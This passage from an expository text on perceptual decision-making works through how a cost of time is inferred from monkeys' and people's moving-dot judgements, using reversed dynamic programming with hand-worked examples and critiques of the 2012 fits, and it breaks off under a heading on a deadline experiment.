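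The flexible bound also scored far better than a constant one on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. For monkey B, the flexible bound scored −809 and the constant bound 26,436, where lower is better. But the fitting method put the constant bound at a disadvantage. The researchers fitted it by the method of Palmer and colleagues, which uses accuracy and mean response times for correct answers, then scored it on the full distributions, where it gave some trials a very low probability. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had fitted the constant bound to the full distributions, with lapses and variable non-decision time.

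### Viewers who misjudge the task

The researchers assumed that their highly trained subjects had learned how often each coherence occurred. Suppose the viewer in the table had not, and instead assumed that every trial had the average coherence of 16.5%. At every stop, this viewer would have a belief of 0.99 but would be right only 84% of the time at 0.2 seconds and 68% at 1 second. If the limit on the total stayed at 0.71, every choice and response time would be the same as before. An observer who assumed that the viewer knew the mixture of coherences would infer that the viewer's standard had dropped from 0.84 to 0.68, when it had stayed at 0.99.

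A viewer who knows that difficulty varies may still misjudge how much it varies. If motion strengths are normally distributed with variance 1, a total of 1 after one second justifies a belief of 0.76. A viewer who thinks the variance is 4 expects more strong motion and reaches 0.81, while one who thinks it is 0.25 reaches 0.67. The formula adds the inverse of the variance to the elapsed time, so the mistake matters less as time passes and would distort the early part of an inferred belief curve more than the later part.

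We cannot detect such mistakes from choices and response times, because these depend on where the limits are and not on what the viewer believes on reaching them. Experiments on confidence provide separate evidence. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys judged moving dots and on half of the trials could take a smaller but certain reward instead of betting on their answer. They took it most often when the motion was weak and brief, and they were more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered. The monkeys must therefore have had some sense of how likely they were to be right on each trial. This supports the idea that belief guides monkeys' choices, but a monkey that overestimated every probability could rank its decisions just as well.

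Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, also modelled monkeys that could bet on their judgements of moving dots. Their model applies Bayes' rule with incomplete knowledge of the task, and it reproduces several known differences between confidence and accuracy, including the hard-easy effect. The assumption in the 2012 study could fail in the same way, if subjects reason soundly from a wrong understanding of the task. Noise may cause a similar error. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* assumes that viewers convert evidence and time into confidence by the same rule whether the motion is steady or erratic. If so, erratic motion should make them more confident when coherence is low, because it moves the total evidence away from zero faster.

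People may also depart from Bayes' rule itself. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018), people sorted stimuli into categories and reported their confidence in two tasks. They took their perceptual uncertainty into account, but simple rules of thumb described their reports better than Bayesian calculation did. Prior expectations are another source of error, as the title of *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* indicates. Such expectations may matter less for the dots, where both directions are equally common, unless a viewer has a long-standing preference for one side.

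However, reported confidence may differ from the belief people use to decide when to stop. Drugowitsch and colleagues point out that belief can be unconscious and that putting it into words may add errors. A person could stop at sensible moments and still give poor confidence ratings, so Adler and Ma's result weakens the assumption without refuting it.

The effect of overconfidence on the inferred cost of time is easiest to calculate in the earlier case of one known difficulty. There, a viewer with a drift of 1 was right 80% of the time, and the total cost of time was 0.307 points per second. If this viewer overrates the evidence and takes the drift to be 1.5, the belief at the bound is 0.89, and the cost that makes the bound optimal under that assumed drift is 0.374. If the viewer takes the drift to be 3, the belief is 0.98 and the cost is 0.249. The error in the inferred cost can go either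 way because overrating the evidence makes another moment of watching seem more informative but also leaves less doubt to remove. The behaviour is identical in all three cases, so an observer who equated belief with accuracy would infer a cost of 0.307 each time.

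## Moving-dot judgements: working backwards from the bound to cost and reward rate

The fitted model gives a curve of belief against decision time. Drugowitsch and colleagues turned each curve into a cost of time by running dynamic programming in reverse. The calculation starts at the end of the longest decision and works back to the start of the trial, finding one cost for each time step. Each curve leads to a single set of costs, provided that the cost of watching depends on time and not on how sure the viewer is.

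### The reversed recursion

Let B(t) be the bound on belief t seconds into a decision. The observer has B(t) from the fitted model and knows the inter-trial interval tᵢ, any extra delay tₚ after an error, how often each coherence occurs, and the rewards, taken here to be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The observer must infer the cost c(t) at every moment and the reward rate ρ. The method works only if the viewer controls when the trial ends. If the experimenter decides how long the dots stay on, the viewer may settle on an answer before the display stops, and the observer cannot tell when that happened.

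The value V(g, t) means the same as in the Bellman equation for repeated trials. *Performance-gated deliberation*, which generalises that equation, describes such values as expected sums of future deviations from the average reward. A negative value therefore means that the viewer's prospects are worse than average, though the viewer may still expect to gain.

At the bound, answering and waiting for one more step have the same value. Setting the two equal and solving for the cost gives

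c(t)·δt = E[V(g′, t + δt)] − B(t) + ρ[tᵢ + (1 − B(t))tₚ] − ρ·δt

The first term is the average value, one step later, of the position of a viewer who is now at the bound. The next two terms subtract the value of answering at once, which is the chance of a reward, B(t), less the charge for the delay before the next trial. The last term removes the charge for the step itself, so that only the internal cost remains. As in the forward problem, the calculation runs from the last moment to the first:

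1. Guess a reward rate ρ. Drugowitsch and colleagues usually started from zero.
2. Let T be the latest decision time in the data, and assume that the viewer never gathers evidence after T. The value of every belief at T is then the value of answering at once, which follows from the rewards, the delays and ρ.
3. Move back one step. Put the bound at that moment and the values one step later into the equation above, and solve for c.
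4. Use this c to calculate the value of every belief at that moment. Between the two limits it is the value of waiting, and elsewhere it is the value of answering.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until t = 0.
6. Check V(½, 0), the value at the start of the trial. If it is not zero, adjust ρ as in the forward problem and go back to step 2.

Step 3 makes waiting and answering equally good only at the limits, but step 4 requires waiting to be better everywhere between them. This requirement is met because new evidence is less likely to reverse a strong leaning than a weak one. For example, a cost that makes the two options equally good at a belief of 0.8 makes waiting better at 0.7 and answering better at 0.9.

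### A calculation by hand

Suppose that the viewer gets at most two separate looks instead of a stream of dots. Each look points to the true direction with probability 0.8, and the viewer must answer after the second. The bound is 0.75 before the first look and 0.65 before the second. For now, each look has a total cost κ, which includes lost future reward, and we ignore the gap between trials.

After the second look nothing remains but to answer, so a belief of g is worth the larger of g and 1 − g.

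A viewer at the bound of 0.65 before the second look would follow that look whichever way it pointed, because a look outweighs a belief of 0.65, and would be right with probability 0.8. Answering at once has an expected reward of 0.65, so looking again and answering at once are equally good if the second look costs 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. At that cost, every belief between 0.35 and 0.65 is worth 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and a belief g outside that range is worth the larger of g and 1 − g.

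Before the first look, a viewer at the bound has a belief of 0.75. The look supports the viewer's leaning with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, which raises the belief to 0.923, where it is best to answer. It contradicts the leaning with probability 0.35, which lowers the belief to 0.429, a position worth 0.65 by the previous step. The average value after looking is 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.8275. Answering at once earns 0.75, so the cost of the first look is 0.0775.

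A trial starts at a belief of ½. The first look moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, both outside the limits, so the viewer answers and is right with probability 0.8. After subtracting the cost of the look, the start of the trial is worth 0.7225.

The cost of the first look depends on the bound before the second look as well as the bound before the first. If the bound before the second look were 0.70, that look would cost 0.10, and a viewer whose first look disagreed would be better off. The first look would then cost 0.095, even though the bound before it is still 0.75.

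The example takes both bounds as given, but an observer could not measure them from evidence this coarse. A viewer who starts at ½ and gets looks of this kind always looks once and then answers, and would do so for any cost up to 0.30 for the first look and any positive cost for the second. The observer could therefore infer only a range of costs. Treating accuracy as belief at the bound would make the inference worse. The viewer is right 80% of the time, and a bound of 0.8 implies a cost of zero for the second look, because that look could at most bring the belief back to ½ and could never reverse the choice. This problem disappears with a continuous stream of evidence, since belief then passes through every intermediate value and the viewer stops exactly at the bound.

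### Finding the reward rate

Suppose the gap between trials lasts as long as 20 looks. The self-consistency condition requires the start value of 0.7225 to equal ρ times the length of the gap, so ρ is 0.7225 / 20, or about 0.036 per look. Subtracting this from the two prices gives internal costs of about 0.041 for the first look and 0.114 for the second. As a check against the behaviour, each trial earns 0.8 on average, less 0.041 for the single look, and lasts 21 looks including the gap, which gives a reward rate of 0.759 / 21, or about 0.036 again.

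The example needed no search because the delay before the next trial was the same after every answer. In that case the charge ρtᵢ reduces the value of answering by the same amount at every belief and every moment. Adding ρtᵢ to all values removes the charge without changing any choice. If U stands for V + ρtᵢ, the equation at the bound becomes

κ(t)·δt = E[U(g′, t + δt)] − B(t)

The reward rate now appears only as part of κ(t), which is c(t) + ρ. At time T, U is simply the larger of g and 1 − g. A single backward pass therefore gives the whole curve of total prices, together with the start value U(½, 0). Then

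ρ = U(½, 0) / tᵢ  and  c(t) = κ(t) − ρ

An error in the interval therefore moves every point on the cost curve up or down by the same amount. With an interval of 30 looks instead of 20, the two internal costs would be 0.053 and 0.126, but the second would still exceed the first by 0.0725. So an observer using an inaccurate interval can be more confident that the cost rises during a trial than that it is positive at any given moment.

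An extra delay after errors complicates the calculation because the charge then depends on belief, so adding a constant to all values no longer removes ρ. As in the case of one known difficulty, the delay also raises the total price at a given bound by an amount that depends on ρ, which itself depends on the price.

Suppose that each error in the example adds a delay of 10 looks. If the observer guesses that ρ is zero, the prices are 0.0775 and 0.15 as before, and the start value is 0.7225. If the guess is 0.05, the penalty for each error rises by half a point, the prices rise to 0.116 and 0.225, and the start value falls to −0.416. The start value changes sign, so the correct ρ lies between the two guesses. A straight line through the two results crosses zero at ρ = 0.032, which gives prices of 0.102 and 0.198. Subtracting ρ leaves internal costs of 0.070 and 0.166.

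The straight line gives the exact answer here. With the bound fixed, the viewer's choices are the same for every guess of ρ, so each value is the sum of a term independent of ρ and a term proportional to it. Drugowitsch and colleagues describe an iterative search, but two guesses are enough once the bound is known. In the forward problem, each new guess moves the bound, so the start value changes nonlinearly with ρ and the search takes longer.

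Under the monkeys' schedule, answering before a minimum time did not bring the drink any sooner. Drugowitsch and colleagues treat the remaining wait as part of the interval. If the minimum is tᵣ, a monkey that answers at an earlier time t faces an interval of tᵢ + (tᵣ − t). Watching for one more step of length δt shortens the later wait by δt, so the monkey loses no future reward. The indifference at the bound therefore gives c(t) itself before tᵣ and c(t) + ρ after it. The minimum runs from the appearance of the dots, but t counts only the time spent gathering evidence, so the observer must also subtract the non-decision time from the minimum.

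Overlooking the minimum time would exaggerate any rise in cost. Suppose that the reward in the two-look example, without the delay after errors, cannot arrive before the end of the first look. The whole price of the first look, 0.0775, is then internal cost. The reward rate ρ is 0.034, so the internal cost of the second look is 0.116. The cost rises by 0.038 between the looks, but subtracting ρ from both prices would give a rise of 0.0725. A program can handle both the minimum time and the delay after errors by keeping ρ in every step and searching for its value.

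### Why only one cost curve fits

If the longest decision lasts one second and each step lasts 5 milliseconds, there are 200 unknown costs, plus the unknown reward rate ρ. The bound at each step gives one equation containing the cost at that step, the later costs and ρ. The self-consistency condition gives the 201st equation. For a given ρ, we can solve the equations from the last step to the first, since each then contains only one unknown cost and has only one solution. The start value then determines ρ.

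Drugowitsch and colleagues write that the belief at decision time and the definition of the task "uniquely determine" the cost function. This holds for one exact bound curve and one set of rewards and delays, so the 500 sampled bounds produce 500 cost curves.

The bound for answering "left" adds no information in this task, because it mirrors the bound for answering "right". Drugowitsch and colleagues considered only symmetric rewards, although they note that the procedure can be adapted to others. If correct "right" answers earned more than correct "left" answers, the two bounds would differ, and there would be two equations for the cost at each moment. If the equations gave different costs, that would be evidence that the viewer was not stopping optimally or that the observer had misjudged the rewards.

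Restricting the cost would also leave more equations than unknowns. For example, an observer who assumed a constant cost would have 201 equations for two unknowns, and no constant cost would fit most bound curves. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* derives the best bound for any c(t) but uses only constant costs in its results, so that the movement of the bound comes entirely from the task.

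Kruse and Strack (2014), in *An inverse optimal stopping problem for diffusion processes*, prove a similar uniqueness result in continuous time and name inferring deliberation costs as one application. In their model, an agent watches a randomly moving quantity and must stop by a deadline. The agent receives a payoff that depends on the quantity and the time, plus a payment that depends only on the time. If two payment schedules make the same stopping boundary optimal and agree at the deadline, they must agree at every earlier moment. A payment that shrinks over time has the same effect as a cost of waiting, so the theorem also determines the cost of each further moment.

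In their proof, Kruse and Strack compare the agent's expected result under the two schedules. Moving the starting point slightly changes this result by an amount that depends on the payoff and the stopping rule. Both are the same under the two schedules, so the change is too. They deduce that any difference between the two payments at time t equals the average difference at the later time when an agent who started below the boundary would stop. An agent who starts far enough below will almost certainly not stop before the deadline, when the payments agree, so the difference at time t must be zero.

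This theorem does not quite cover the moving-dot task, which has two bounds instead of one. Tracking the viewer's belief in whichever answer they currently favour would leave only one bound. But that belief can never fall below ½, so the last step of the proof, which starts the agent further and further from the bound, would not work. For the dots, the argument relies on counting unknowns and equations.

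Both arguments assume that the cost depends only on time. If it may also depend on belief, each moment has one unknown cost for every level of belief (500 in the grid that Drugowitsch and colleagues used). The bound still supplies only one equation per moment, which applies to a viewer at the bound. Between the bounds, the viewer's choice to continue shows only that the cost is low enough to make continuing worthwhile.

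In the two-look example, the cost of the second look must be 0.15 at a belief of 0.65. At a belief of 0.429, it could be 0.05 or 0.20, and the viewer would look in either case. If it is 0.05, the cost of the first look is 0.1125 for a viewer at the bound of 0.75; if it is 0.20, the cost of that first look is 0.06. The cost of the first look at a belief of ½, which is the only cost that a viewer who starts there ever incurs, could be anything up to 0.30. The reward rate depends on that cost, so the observer cannot determine the reward rate either.

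Kruse and Strack show that if the payment can depend on the moving quantity as well as the time, then for any stopping region, some payment makes that region optimal. The payment only has to cancel the original payoff everywhere and add one unit for stopping inside the region.

The cost of watching could plausibly depend on belief. A viewer who enjoys learning would gain more from watching at a belief of ½ than at 0.9, when there is less left to learn, while one who dislikes uncertainty might find a belief of ½ the most unpleasant. In the analysis by Drugowitsch and colleagues, the reward includes any satisfaction or annoyance that depends only on the outcome, and c(t) includes costs that depend on time. Feelings that depend on current belief are not included in either. If the bound on belief falls during a trial, an analyst who ignores these feelings could mistake them for a cost that changes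 with time.

### The assumption about the last moment

Unlike the forward calculation, the reverse calculation cannot place its last moment far beyond the decisions of interest, because there is no bound to work from after the last observed decision. Ruling out watching after that decision means assuming that the cost of watching becomes prohibitively high at T.

A real viewer could presumably have watched past T. Removing that option lowers the value of waiting, so the inferred cost of time is too low, especially just before T. For example, the last 5 milliseconds of dots could almost never reverse a belief of 0.8. If the viewer is still willing to watch them at that belief, and nothing can follow, the observer must conclude that watching costs almost nothing.

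The error is easy to calculate for the earlier viewer with one known difficulty, a drift of 1 and a constant bound of 0.8. This viewer's true cost of time is always 0.307 points per second. Kruse and Strack give a formula for the payment that uses a hypothetical process, which starts on the bound and is pushed back whenever it would cross. Adapting this formula to two symmetric bounds gives the costs that an observer would infer.

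| Time before T (s) | True price | Inferred price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.302 |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.295 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.276 |
| 0.2 | 0.307 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.094 |

The error is almost gone half a second before T. In 500 trials, this viewer's longest decision would typically take a little over two seconds, while 95% of decisions would take at most 1.07 seconds, so placing T at the longest decision time keeps the estimated cost of time accurate for nearly all decisions. Discarding the slowest 5% of trials and placing T at 1.07 seconds would instead make the last 0.3 seconds of the curve clearly too low. The error probably reaches further back when difficulty varies, because belief then changes more slowly late in the trial.

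The error lowers the estimated cost of time towards the end of a trial, so it could hide a late rise in the cost but cannot create one.

### The size of the time step

Shortening the time step from 5 to 2 milliseconds made no difference in the cases that Drugowitsch and colleagues tested. Drugowitsch explains why the step should be neither long nor extremely short. The formula for the change in belief during a step leaves out the chance that the viewer reaches a limit partway through, which matters more for long steps. A very short step barely changes the belief, so on a grid of separate levels nearly all the probability stays where it was. For a viewer with a drift of 1 and a belief of 0.8, 5 milliseconds of dots typically move the belief by about 0.023, or 11 levels on a grid of 500. A step a hundred times shorter would move it by only about one level, so shorter steps require a finer grid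 and a longer computation.

Small errors matter more in the reverse calculation than in the forward one, because the observer divides a small difference between values by the length of the step. At an internal cost of 0.139 points per second, as in one of the earlier examples, 5 milliseconds of watching cost 0.0007 points. An error of that size in the average value of the next step would either double the inferred cost or reduce it to zero.

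To check the whole method, Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated 6,000 trials of a viewer who stopped optimally under a known cost, then estimated the cost from the simulated choices and response times as they would for a real subject. They did this for constant, linear and quadratic costs. The estimates were biased in the first 100 milliseconds of decision time, so they report their subjects' costs only after that point. Hardly any decisions end so early, which may leave the bound there poorly determined. Because the simulated viewer was built to follow the assumed model, the check tests the fitting and the arithmetic but not the assumption that monkeys and people stop optimally.

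## Moving-dot judgements: the costs found in two monkeys and six people

The check with simulated viewers used an easier task than the real subjects faced. Drugowitsch and colleagues gave the simulated viewer one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error, with two seconds between trials and no minimum time before a reward. After the first 100 milliseconds, the method recovered the true cost from 6,000 trials, whether that cost was constant, rose linearly or rose with the square of time. The real subjects supplied fewer trials. An estimate from one person, based on about 562 trials, should be about three times as uncertain as the simulated ones, because sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials.

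### The estimated curves

For both monkeys, the cost of time was constant or rose only slightly at first, then climbed steeply from about 400 milliseconds into the decision for monkey B and 650 milliseconds for monkey N. The fitted limit on accumulated evidence started higher for B than for N and fell quickly. N's limit rose at first and then declined gradually, which matches N's more spread-out response times.

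The six people's pooled cost was flat for about 200 milliseconds, dipped slightly below zero for about 150 milliseconds, and then rose almost in a straight line. Over the same span of time, it rose about a fifth as much as monkey B's cost and half as much as monkey N's.

These ratios depend on how each subject valued an error. If correct answers and errors are followed by the same delay, the total cost of time is proportional to the difference in value between them. A subjective penalty of 1 point per error therefore doubles every rise in the inferred cost, and a penalty of 2 points triples it. If the people had a subjective penalty of 1 point per error and monkey N had none, the inferred cost would rise by about the same amount for both.

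Drugowitsch and colleagues repeated the analysis with penalties of 0, 1 and 2 points and found the same general shape each time. The algebra makes this almost inevitable, because changing the penalty mainly stretches the curve and moves it up or down. For the earlier viewer who was right 80% of the time with a two-second interval, the three penalties give very different internal costs of −0.030, 0.441 and 0.911 points per second. We can therefore see a rise without knowing the penalty, but the agreement between the three analyses isn't further evidence that the rise is real.

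### What zero means on these curves

Before pooling the human data, Drugowitsch and colleagues shifted each person's cost curve so that its average was zero at 100 milliseconds. The dip below zero therefore means only that the cost was lower than at 100 milliseconds, not that people enjoyed watching the dots. That reference point lies at the edge of the period in which the simulated estimates were biased, so an estimate that was slightly too high there would produce a dip afterwards.

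The pooling also gave more weight to the more precise estimates and assumed that all six people shared one true cost curve, so its error band leaves out differences between people. If one person's cost were estimated at 0 and another's at 1, each with a standard error of 0.1, the pooled estimate would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07, although neither person had a cost near 0.5. The pooled rise was significantly different from zero by this measure, but that doesn't establish that each person's cost rose.

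Monkey B's cost also dipped below zero, presumably before it began to climb at 400 milliseconds. This dip is harder to explain, because before the minimum reward time there is no reward rate to subtract, and the inferred cost is just the value of another moment of evidence, which can't be negative. The dip is probably an estimation error.

### How much the fit establishes

The flexible bound fit every subject better than the constant bound, though by very different margins. The variance explained in the table is averaged over accuracy and mean response time. A lower Akaike criterion score is better, and analysts usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence.

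| Subject | Variance explained | Akaike score, flexible bound | Akaike score, constant bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey B | 98.7% | −809 | 26,436 |
| Monkey N | 98.7% | 620 | 48,006 |
| AH | 96.1% | −168 | 34 |
| EH | 94.8% | 245 | 347 |
| JD | 93.6% | −558 | 516 |
| JP | 98.7% | −330 | 2,755 |
| MK | 98.3% | −504 | 2,042 |
| MM | 95.3% | −262 | 108 |

The size of these gaps is partly due to the different methods used to fit the two models. More importantly, the failure of a constant bound does not rule out a constant cost, because when difficulty varies, a viewer with a constant cost should lower the bound during the trial. A direct test would compare the flexible bound's score with that of a model in which the viewer stops optimally under a constant cost. Drugowitsch and colleagues instead relied on the estimated cost curves, which rose by more than their uncertainty.

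### Early answers that brought nothing sooner

The monkeys' schedule provides evidence of a cost without the need to reverse dynamic programming. Monkey B's drink was delayed only if it answered after 651 milliseconds, and monkey N's only if it answered after 1,084, so a monkey that found watching costless would have watched at least that long. But B made 51% of its decisions before its drink would have been delayed, and N made 92%. Drugowitsch and colleagues also point to an experiment by Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) in which the experimenter decided how long the dots stayed on. Monkeys ignored evidence that arrived late in long trials, although ignoring it saved no time.

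The argument assumes that the monkeys had learned the minimum time and could judge when it had passed. A monkey that expected the drink immediately after its answer would have had a reason to hurry even if watching took no effort.

The percentages are also weak evidence of how large the cost is. On an easy trial, belief approaches 1 within a fraction of a second, and even a tiny cost then makes stopping worthwhile. Early answers on hard trials would be more informative, because the monkey gave up a larger expected gain in accuracy by stopping.

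### Effort, the reward schedule and instructions

Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that the cost may be the effort of attending to the dots, which would be low at first and then rise rapidly. In the monkeys, however, they noticed that the rise seemed to begin near the minimum reward time, which differed between the two animals. A purely metabolic cost of attention would not depend on the experimenter's schedule. They propose that each monkey distributed its attention so that the cost of watching was low until the minimum time and high only afterwards.

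The minimum and the start of the rise in cost match more closely for monkey B than for monkey N. Neither monkey's accuracy rose above chance for response times under 200 milliseconds, so non-decision time was at least that long. Subtracting it puts the minimum at no more than 451 milliseconds of decision time for B, whose cost began to rise at 400, and no more than 884 for N, whose cost began to rise at 650. N's non-decision time would have to be 434 milliseconds for the minimum and the start of the rise to coincide. With only two animals, the one with the later minimum would also have an even chance of having the later rise.

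Monkey N may have misjudged the minimum time. Suppose it thought that waiting more than 850 milliseconds to answer would delay the drink, and so began to count lost future reward from then on. The analysis counts no lost reward until 1,084 milliseconds, so it would record that loss as a rise in internal cost. This rise could be no larger than the reward rate ρ. Successive sets of dots began at least 3.1 seconds apart, so if watching was not itself rewarding, ρ was at most about 0.32 per second, in units of the value of a correct answer. The mistaken rise should disappear after the true minimum, but 95% of N's responses came within 1,134 milliseconds, which leaves only about 50 milliseconds of well-sampled data to test this.

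Drugowitsch and colleagues argued that the schedule did not cause the rise, because the people had no minimum time. But the feedback tone never sounded within the first second, so the human data can't cleanly rule out the schedule. Subtracting the people's non-decision times, about 260 to 410 milliseconds, puts this minimum between 590 and 740 milliseconds into the decision. The analysis should not have subtracted ρ for times before this minimum. Correcting this would raise the first part of each person's curve by ρ, and so reduce any rise across the minimum. The rise between about 350 and 590 milliseconds would remain, because both ends would move up by the same amount.

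That part of the rise may have another source. Four of the six people had a target response time of about 800 milliseconds, which corresponds to a decision time of roughly 390 to 540 milliseconds. The pooled cost began to rise at about 350 milliseconds. If people accepted weaker evidence as the target time approached, the inferred cost would rise at about this point whether or not watching was becoming more tiring. Since their pay did not depend on performance, an instruction about speed may have mattered more to them than the number of correct answers per minute. The pooled curve does not separate these four from the two who had no target.

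### Whether the bound falls at all

The calculation starts from the fitted bound, but psychologists disagree about whether decision makers lower their bounds during a decision. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes the evidence as mixed, citing analyses of existing data by Hawkins and colleagues (2015) and by Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith (2016).

Slow errors are part of the evidence for a falling bound. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, with constant bounds equally far from the starting point, errors take as long on average as correct answers at the same coherence. In the data, errors are usually slower. A falling bound explains this because later decisions are made on less evidence and so are more often wrong.

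A constant bound can produce the same pattern if the drift varies between trials of the same coherence, perhaps because attention fluctuates. Suppose the earlier viewer, with a constant limit of 0.71 on the total, has a drift of 0.67 on half of the trials at a single coherence and 2.69 on the other half. Decisions on the strong-drift trials come early and are nearly always right. At one second, about nine in ten decisions come from weak-drift trials. Accuracy at this coherence therefore falls from 88% for decisions at 0.2 seconds to 75% for decisions at one second.

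The constant-bound model in the 2012 comparison did not let the drift or the starting point vary in this way. Its poor scores are therefore evidence against the simplest constant-bound model, but the comparison did not test more flexible versions. The same objection applies to the monkeys' falling accuracy at each coherence, which Drugowitsch and colleagues took as support for a falling bound.

The slowest responses may help to distinguish between the explanations, because a constant bound lets some decisions run very long, whereas a falling bound cuts them off. Bhui (2019) tested the two in a task designed to link perceptual decisions with value-based choices, and found that falling bounds fitted most participants better. Constant bounds described accuracy and mean response times well but missed the truncated tail of slow responses. This result suggests that people can lower their bounds,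 but it does not establish whether the six people in the earlier experiment did so.

Estimating the bound is also difficult because the observer sees only the sum of decision time and non-decision time. *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model*, by Hadian Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues, uses extra information about non-decision time to better estimate how the bound changes.

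O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* that brain recordings offer a different kind of evidence, because models with quite different mechanisms can predict similar choices. While monkeys judged moving dots, Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008) recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, where activity appears to track accumulated evidence. One group of neurons fires more as evidence for "right" builds up, and another fires more as evidence for "left" builds up. Averaging the two groups' activity cancels the effect of the evidence and leaves the urgency signal, a component that rises with time in both groups.

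A rising urgency signal has the same effect as a falling bound. Suppose the monkey answers when either group's activity has increased by 10 units. With no urgency, the evidence must add all 10, but if urgency has already added 4 to both groups, the evidence needs to add only 6. The recordings matched Drugowitsch and colleagues' prediction that the urgency signal would be the same at every coherence. They predicted this because the viewer doesn't know the coherence and the best bound depends only on belief and time.

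The researchers did not try to calculate the bound from the urgency signal, because the conversion depends on how neurons represent evidence. A rising signal, like a falling bound, also does not show whether the cost of time rises.

### What a constant bound would do to the inferred cost

If the limit on accumulated evidence were constant, the inferred cost would fall during the trial. Malhotra and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the problem, with two levels of difficulty and evidence that arrives in single steps. They show that the best limit must fall to zero if some trials are uninformative, like those at 0% coherence, even if observing has no cost of its own and the viewer only wants to maximise the reward rate. With a mixture of easy and medium trials, the best limit may stay constant or rise.

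We can see the effect on the inferred cost in the viewer whose limit is always 0.71 and who faces the six coherences equally often. Just before this viewer reaches the limit, stopping is almost as good as watching until the total reaches either limit, so the expected gain in accuracy from continuing must equal the expected cost of the extra time. Dividing the gain by the extra time gives an average cost per unit of time for the rest of the decision.

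| Time into the decision (s) | Average price for the rest of the decision (points per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.08 |

If the cost of watching were constant, the average would be the same in every row. The averages fall because the trials still undecided are increasingly the hard and impossible ones, where further watching achieves little. If a viewer still requires the same amount of evidence on these trials and is stopping optimally, that viewer's cost of watching must fall over time. Subtracting a constant reward rate from the cost would not change this trend.

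An observer who chose a constant bound would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from Drugowitsch and colleagues about how the cost changes. The observer could also reasonably conclude that the viewer uses a fixed rule out of habit or because it is simple, in which case the inferred numbers would not be costs.

### Urgency as lost opportunity

*Normative solutions to the speed/accuracy trade-off in perceptual decision-making* (Drugowitsch, 2015) lists effort and attention as internal costs of taking longer to decide, and lost future opportunities to earn reward elsewhere as an external one. Under optimal stopping, lost opportunity adds the same cost per unit time, ρ, throughout the trial, so it can't by itself explain why the internal cost left after subtracting ρ should rise.

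*Performance-gated deliberation* (2022) proposes a simpler stopping rule in which lost opportunity directly produces urgency. At each moment the viewer compares the reward lost by answering now rather than with certainty to the reward already lost by waiting. The first loss is 1 − g for a viewer who favours "right" and earns 1 for a correct answer, and the second is ρt. The viewer answers once the loss from waiting is as large as the loss from answering, so the bound on belief is 1 − ρt. If ρ is 0.2 per second, the viewer requires a belief of 0.9 after half a second, 0.8 after one second and 0.6 after two.

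This rule generally differs from the optimal one, which minimises the expected sum of the two losses, so an observer who assumed optimal stopping would infer the wrong cost of time. If all trials were equally hard, the optimal bound for a constant cost of time would also be constant. The observer would therefore interpret a bound that starts near certainty and falls to ½ as a cost that starts near zero and climbs steeply, even though the viewer used 0.2 per second throughout.

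The rule explained two monkeys' choices and neural urgency better than the optimal solutions did in a guessing task where the evidence changed throughout each trial and the incentive to decide early varied between blocks. Its predictions for urgency in the moving-dots task also matched the recordings within their margin of error. According to the paper, the rule is appealing because an animal can track its recent rate of reward without learning a new set of values whenever conditions change.

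The rising costs inferred in 2012 could therefore reflect a real increase in the cost of each second, or a decision rule that loosens over time while that cost stays constant. Kira and colleagues manipulated the cost of time directly to test how closely people's bounds follow it.

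## An experiment that made time more costly

The 2012 study inferred a cost of time from behaviour but had no independent measure to check it against. Kira and colleagues added a cost of known size and tested whether people's bounds moved in response.

Four people judged moving dots in 40 sessions of 13 minutes each, with the same six coherences as in the earlier experiments and two seconds between trials. A correct answer earned one point and an error lost one. The researchers asked the participants to maximise their points per minute, and after each trial the screen showed their recent rate and their total so far. The points had no cash value, since the participants either volunteered or received an hourly wage.

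In the first ten sessions, participants could watch for up to five seconds, which was longer than any of them needed. In the next 20, half of the trials had a hidden deadline. If the participant had not answered by then, the trial ended with no change in points, as it did after a blink or a stray eye movement. Kira and colleagues based the deadlines on each person's earlier response times, so that someone who kept to the old pace would lose about 10% of trials. The last ten sessions had no deadlines. The researchers did not tell participants about any of the changes.

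### The size of the added cost

The cost of waiting one more second under this schedule is the chance that the deadline falls in that second, multiplied by what the participant would lose. For one participant, the deadlines began 0.6 seconds after the dots appeared and came at 1.48 seconds on average. If a trial has a deadline that has not yet passed, the chance per second that it arrives at time t is (t − 0.6)/0.7², which rises over time. But a trial that has lasted a long time probably has no deadline. The table combines the two effects for a participant with a belief of 0.8, who would earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average by answering.

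| Time since the dots appeared (s) | Probability that the trial has a deadline | Chance of cancellation per second | Added cost (points per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The true cost is slightly lower, because a cancelled trial also ends a little sooner. Even so, for part of the trial the deadlines roughly double the cost of time for someone who earns about 0.2 points per second. The best bound also drops before 0.6 seconds, because the upcoming risk of cancellation makes waiting less valuable.

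### What the participants did

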